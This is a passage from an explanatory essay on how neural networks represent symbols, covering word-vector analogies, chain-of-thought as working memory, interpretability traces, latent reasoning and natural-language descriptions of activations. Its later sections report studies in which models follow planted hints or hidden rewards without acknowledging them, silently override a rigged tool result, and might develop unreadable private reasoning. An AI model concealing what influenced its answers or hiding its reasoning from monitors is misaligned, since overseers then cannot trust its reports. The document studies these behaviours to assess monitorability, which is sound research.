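A reader may also identify the symbols and roles correctly but wrongly predict how the network will handle new sentences. A network with vectors for "hedgehog", "subject" and "object" may still fail to process a hedgehog correctly in one of those roles, because the vectors may follow a pattern that the network cannot extend.

The word-vector table mentioned earlier shows how this can happen. Suppose that training has produced these entries:

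man = (1, 1), woman = (1, 4)

king = (3, 1), queen = (3, 4)

prince = (2, 1), princess = (2, 4)

Here king − man + woman = (3, 4), which is exactly the vector for "queen", and the same calculation works for "princess". The vectors are perfectly systematic, but each row of the table started with random numbers. If we remove the sentences that contain "queen" and train again, the row for "queen" keeps its starting values, perhaps (−2, 0.5), while the other five words may end up with the same vectors as before.

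A researcher who studies those five words can work out that "queen" belongs at (3, 4), but the model can't, because it never calculates one row from the others. The test on unseen pairs described earlier has the same limitation, because its pairs were new to the formula but not to the model.

A transformer is more than a table because it applies the same weights to every token, which gives it a way to treat new combinations like old ones. McCoy and colleagues therefore present the table as a possible explanation for results such as the errors with "hedgehog", which came from networks that had to translate English sentences into representations of their meaning. They leave open whether it applies to larger networks.

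The weekday circles provide another example of the gap. Engels and colleagues tested three models on 49 questions about days and 144 about months.

| Model | Days | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles, but it scores about what guessing would give (7 and 12). Llama and Mistral can do the calendar problems, but both failed at the same kind of arithmetic in plain numbers, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7). A symbolic rule for adding around a cycle would work equally well for months and numbers, so these models were not using a general rule of that sort for months.

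Those models date from 2019 to 2024. By 2025, Griffiths and colleagues thought the gap between networks and people was smaller than ever, but not closed. Language models could combine ideas that are unlikely to have appeared together in training, for example by writing a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes. Image generators could draw a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square, but they still gave objects the wrong properties and made mistakes when a prompt had many attributes or asked for something statistically rare. Griffiths and colleagues also argue that networks trained on many small problems predict people's mixture of rules and shortcuts better than purely symbolic models do.

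A single failure rate is hard to give for the newest models because they were trained on so much text that most combinations of common words are not new to them. A model could therefore answer nearly every ordinary question correctly either because its training covered almost all the combinations or because it has learned to calculate the answers for those it never saw. The computer-checked proofs of 2026 don't show which explanation is right, because a proof checker discards the attempts in which a model combined the steps wrongly.

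A fair test would use combinations known to be absent from the training data, such as an invented word used as an object after appearing only as a subject in training. Researchers could then compare the vector the model produces for that word as an object with the one the tensor product formula predicts. If the vector is far from the prediction, the model has failed to build the representation. If it is close but the model still answers incorrectly, the problem is in how later layers use the vector.

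## Do the words a model writes show what its vectors are doing?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer a hard question. This text, called a chain of thought, consists of discrete symbols that anyone who knows the language can read. If these words stood for the steps that the network computes, we could read its reasoning without tensor products.

### The text as memory

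A model writes one token at a time. The text passes through all the layers as vectors, the last layer gives every possible next token a probability, and the program picks one. The model then runs again on the longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this loop as

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where Sₖ is the text after k tokens, M is one run of the model, and ⊕ attaches the new token to the end. A single run can do only as much work as the layers allow. By writing down an intermediate result, the model can start its next run from there.

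Levy and colleagues compare the model to someone solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word in that time. This person would write down partial results, perhaps in a private shorthand, and leave out anything they could work out again in ten seconds. A visitor who read the board as a full explanation could misunderstand it, because the board is incomplete and its words may not have their usual meanings.

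Levy and colleagues illustrate both problems with the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number depends on all the earlier ones. A program that writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 uses the first five numbers to calculate the sixth, but the list leaves out the multiplications and additions. The program could also add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 from every number it reads. It would then write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and work just as well, but a reader who didn't know about the added 10 would misinterpret every number.

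Writing a token discards most of the information in the vector that produced it. A choice among 100,000 tokens conveys at most about 17 bits, while the vector has thousands of numbers. But the model can reread the token any number of times without error. Each written step roughly corresponds to one settling of the network in Hinton's rational inference.

### Carrying the one

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add the ones to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

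To find out what the model had done, the researchers built a substitute for it in which 30 million sparse features replaced the MLPs. They then traced which features contributed to which, and so to the answer. Two paths ran side by side:

1. *Approximate size.* Features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92.
2. *Last digit.* Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for a sum ending in 5.

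The only number within five of 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Neither path carries a 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text and learned to add by a separate process.

In this case the model wrote its explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have helped produce the answer. If a model writes down the carried 1 before answering, it can read the 1 back and use it, so the school method may be part of the computation.

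The hidden method is also partly symbolic. The last-digit feature works like one entry in an addition table, and it applies to more than written sums. In a list of references, it was active at volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, so the volume's publication year was 1959 + 36, which ends in 5. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

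Models also take steps they never write down. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and features for Texas were active while it computed the answer. Replacing them with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". These edits to the real model are better evidence than the traces alone, which describe the substitute model. Lindsey and colleagues found the traces satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are from those successful cases.

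A result that a model has computed but not written down can override one that appears in its context. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a test in which a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. A similar trace indicated that it had worked out the answer while reading the question, and that it attended more strongly to that stored result than to the tool's output.

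### Do models mention what influenced them?

To test written reasoning on a larger scale, researchers plant a hint in a multiple-choice question and see whether a model that follows the hint acknowledges it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 with six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young repeated the test on twelve open-weight models, whose acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

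Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has since tried the hints on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. All of them sometimes followed incorrect hints. The GPT-5.6 models did so more often than most, but rarely mentioned the hints. These rates are rough, because only a summary of the newest models' reasoning is available, and it may leave out a mention of the hint. The rates also depend on which language model is used to check the transcripts. Claude 3 Opus found far fewer acknowledgments than Claude Opus 4.8 did in the same transcripts, and Redwood could not reproduce the published figures for DeepSeek-R1.

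If the text is a memory, a model should need to write down only what it can't work out in a single run. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested this on eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, by repeating an experiment that Emmons and colleagues had run on Google's Gemini models. For each model, they chose 60 graduate-level science questions that it answered correctly at least half the time, and planted a wrong answer in one of two ways. The simple hint gave the letter of the wrong answer. The complex hint gave a calculation that produced the letter, such as (X + D) mod 4, where A is 0, B is 1 and so on. This gives (23 + 3) mod 4 = 2, which is C.

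The researchers counted how often a model chose the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint, and subtracted how often it chose that answer when there was no hint. With simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it fell to 5 points for GPT-5.5 and close to zero for most other models. The main exception was a Qwen model at 17 points, which received a different type of complex hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints, but it nearly always wrote out the calculation.

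The results fit the idea that the text serves as memory, though models may also be less likely to follow a hint once they have to reason about it. Dhoot and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

They also measured how much accuracy a model loses on the hint calculations when it has to answer immediately. On problems such as (4657 × 3286) mod 4, Claude Opus 4.8 lost at most 12 points and GPT-5.5 lost 44 to 56. (The problem is easier than it looks, because only the last two digits of each number matter.) One model can therefore do silently a calculation that another needs to write out. Models also often wrote out calculations they could have done silently, so a written step is not always necessary.

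What a model writes also depends on its training. Dhoot and colleagues gave simple hints to versions of OLMo 3, an open model, saved at different stages of training. After training on example answers, the model often worked out the right answer, noted that the hint differed, and wrote that it was going with the hint. After the next stage, which trains a model on preferences between pairs of answers, it more often constructed a new argument for the hinted answer. Such an argument reads like better reasoning but reveals less about where the answer came from. The share of followed hints that the model concealed rose from 43% to 57%.

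### Which written steps matter?

Some written reasoning comes after the model has settled on its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b from their vectors. On easy questions of fact, the probes could predict the answer long before a reader of the text could. Stopping the model once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on these questions and up to 30% on hard science questions, with similar accuracy. Changes of direction in the text were more informative, because they occurred almost only in responses where the probes' predictions also shifted by a large amount.

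In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of individual steps. They cut off a response after each step, had the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached the original answer. In one geometry problem, a remark that there might be an error in the problem setup did not change that share. A similar remark about the coordinates of point A raised it from about 52% to 94%, because it led the model to a sign error. The text was clearly part of the computation, but the wording gave little indication of which remark mattered. Language models that tried to pick out the important steps from the text scored far below the maximum the measurements allowed.

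Looking inside a network does not always predict its behaviour better than reading its text. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations of a model's behaviour by changing its prompt. For Qwen3-8B, none of the interpretability tools tested gave better predictions than the transcript alone.

### Reasoning without words

A model can also reason in several steps without choosing a word after each one. Hao and colleagues introduced a method for this, called Coconut, in 2024. As *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains, it takes the vector from which the model would normally choose its next token and feeds it straight back in, as if it were the vector of a word. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) gives a general formula for such methods, which in simplified notation is

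hₜ = F(question, e₁, …, eₜ)

eₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ)

Here F is the transformer, hₜ is its final vector at step t, and g either leaves that vector unchanged or applies a learned adjustment. Coconut's training starts with written reasoning and gradually replaces the written steps with vectors.

The attraction is that a vector can keep several possible next steps open. A related method, Soft Thinking, makes this easy to see, because it feeds back a weighted mixture of word vectors. If the model gives "left" a probability of 60% and "right" 40%, the next input is

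0.6 × left + 0.4 × right

A model that reasons in text would have to pick one of the two and might not detect a mistake until much later. But when a model reasons without tokens, nothing resets small errors, and *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes noise building up from step to step, as it does when a point on the weekday circle is copied repeatedly.

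By 2026 there were many variants. One, Huginn, runs the same block of layers as many times as needed, according to the survey *The Latent Space* (2026). Some of the research still uses small models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), for example, examines versions of GPT-2 and of models with about one and four billion parameters. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) replaces written reasoning with discrete tokens that are not ordinary words. These tokens are symbols by the definition used here, although people cannot read them. The models in the hint studies, by contrast, reason in ordinary text.

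Hinton raised the possibility that models' reasoning could become unreadable in a July 2025 interview on the One Decision podcast, *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop*. He pointed out that people can see what a model is thinking because chains of thought are currently in English, but added, "I wouldn't be surprised if they developed their own language for thinking".

The remark is consistent with his view that symbols exist only in the outside world, because a chain of thought is in the outside world. The model writes it down and reads it back, and Hinton's point that words going in and coming out do not imply words in between applies to every pass through this loop. His remark could describe two different developments. One is a private code of discrete tokens, like the Catalan numbers with 10 added. This would still be a symbol system, and people might decipher it by swapping tokens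 and watching what changes. The other is reasoning in the style of Coconut, which might contain no discrete tokens at all. Reading it would involve all the difficulties of reading vectors.

### Descriptions of vectors in ordinary language

When a model has written nothing, another model can try to describe its vectors in words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced language models that receive activation vectors in their prompt, along with a question about them. They train on questions with known answers, such as which words came just before. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained such models, simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by up to 10%, and some answers were confident but made up.

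Their own natural language autoencoders, described earlier, need no questions. One model is trained to describe a vector so that a second model can closely rebuild it from the description. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can identify a vector without being true of it. Suppose a network has only two states, one for odd numbers and one for even. The describing model could write "it is raining" for odd and "it is snowing" for even. If the second model learned the same code, it would rebuild both vectors perfectly.

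*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) identifies a related gap. Training compares the rebuilt vector with a single target, so it never requires a description to rule out other accounts of that target.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found evidence against a code as arbitrary as the one about rain and snow. Paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French or shuffling their paragraphs made the rebuilt vectors only slightly worse, so the second model seems to respond to what the descriptions mean. Deleting true claims also worsened the vectors more, on average, than deleting false ones. But the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly constant during training while the rebuilt vectors improved, as one would expect from Šekrst and Geld's objection.

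Editing a description is a better check. In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward did appear in the descriptions of its vectors. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions and used the edit to shift the model's vector, as they had with the rabbit and the mouse. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random vector. But the behaviour was fragile and did not appear in the public version of the model. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited state affects the choice, but they point out that this state could be a belief about the reward, a record of the instructions or just a tendency towards certain outputs.

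None of this makes the state sentence-like, any more than a forecaster's description makes a pressure map sentence-like. The describing model writes sentences because it is prompted to write four or five snippets of text, and because it was first trained on summaries written by another Claude model, whose style it kept.

Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" does not test for sentence structure either, because it changes which concepts are present, and a list containing "even" and "penalty" might have the same effect. The swap test suggested earlier would be stricter. Here it would exchange "even" and "odd" in "even numbers are rewarded and odd numbers are penalized". But the second model might add the sentence structure itself when it rebuilds the vector. Researchers would therefore also need to give Claude both versions of the instructions and check that the descriptions of its original vectors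 pair the words correctly each time.
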